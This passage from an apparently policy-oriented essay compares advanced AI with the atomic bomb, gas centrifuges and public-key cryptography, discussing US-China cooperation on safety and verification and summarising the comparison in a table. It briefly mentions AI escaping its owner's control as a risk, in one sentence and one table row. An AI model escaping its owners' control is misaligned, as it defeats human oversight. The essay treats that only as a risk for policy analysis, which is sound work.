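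They conclude that rivals could most safely cooperate on shared protocols and on methods for verifying agreements. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits this advice. But the channel will not help them verify a limit on AI development, so avoiding technical work may leave the two governments unprepared if they later want such a limit.

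RAND also notes that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. AI has an advantage here because many of its experts already know each other. In 2017 Chinese researchers overtook British ones as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, though most such papers still have only American authors.

A leader has a selfish reason to share safety methods if a rival's accident could harm everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that joint research makes whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. But Stafford and colleagues' warning about small advances in safety applies here, because sharing one might persuade a rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

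### AI beside the three older technologies

No earlier technology is a complete precedent for AI. Training a frontier model resembles making a nuclear weapon, because it takes scarce equipment that governments can try to control. Once released, a model spreads like encryption software. Like a centrifuge plant, a model can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. These older technologies offer little guidance on AI that speeds up its own development or escapes its owner's control.

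| Feature | Advanced AI | Atomic bomb | Gas centrifuge | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | Companies, mostly American | The American government, with British help | A Soviet institute with German and Austrian specialists | A British secret agency |
| Length of the lead | Weeks between American companies; 3 to 7 months over China | 4 years | Several years, until Zippe brought the knowledge west | About 6 years for the idea, 3 for a practical method |
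| Cost of copying the finished product | Almost nothing for someone who has the weights | High | High at first, later modest | Almost nothing |
| Scarce physical input | Advanced chips | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Precision parts, though simple machines need few | None |
| Civilian demand | Very large, across the economy | None for the weapon, some for nuclear power | Fuel for power stations | Very large, from businesses and individuals |
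| What use reveals to rivals | Answers from which they can train their own models | That a bomb is possible, but little of the design | Very little, because a plant is easy to hide | The whole method, once it is public |
| Event that settled opinion on the danger | None so far | Hiroshima | None | None |
| Help in building its successor | Already considerable | None | None | None |
| Danger to the owner without an enemy | Accidents and possibly loss of control | Accidental or unauthorised explosion | Industrial accidents | Little |
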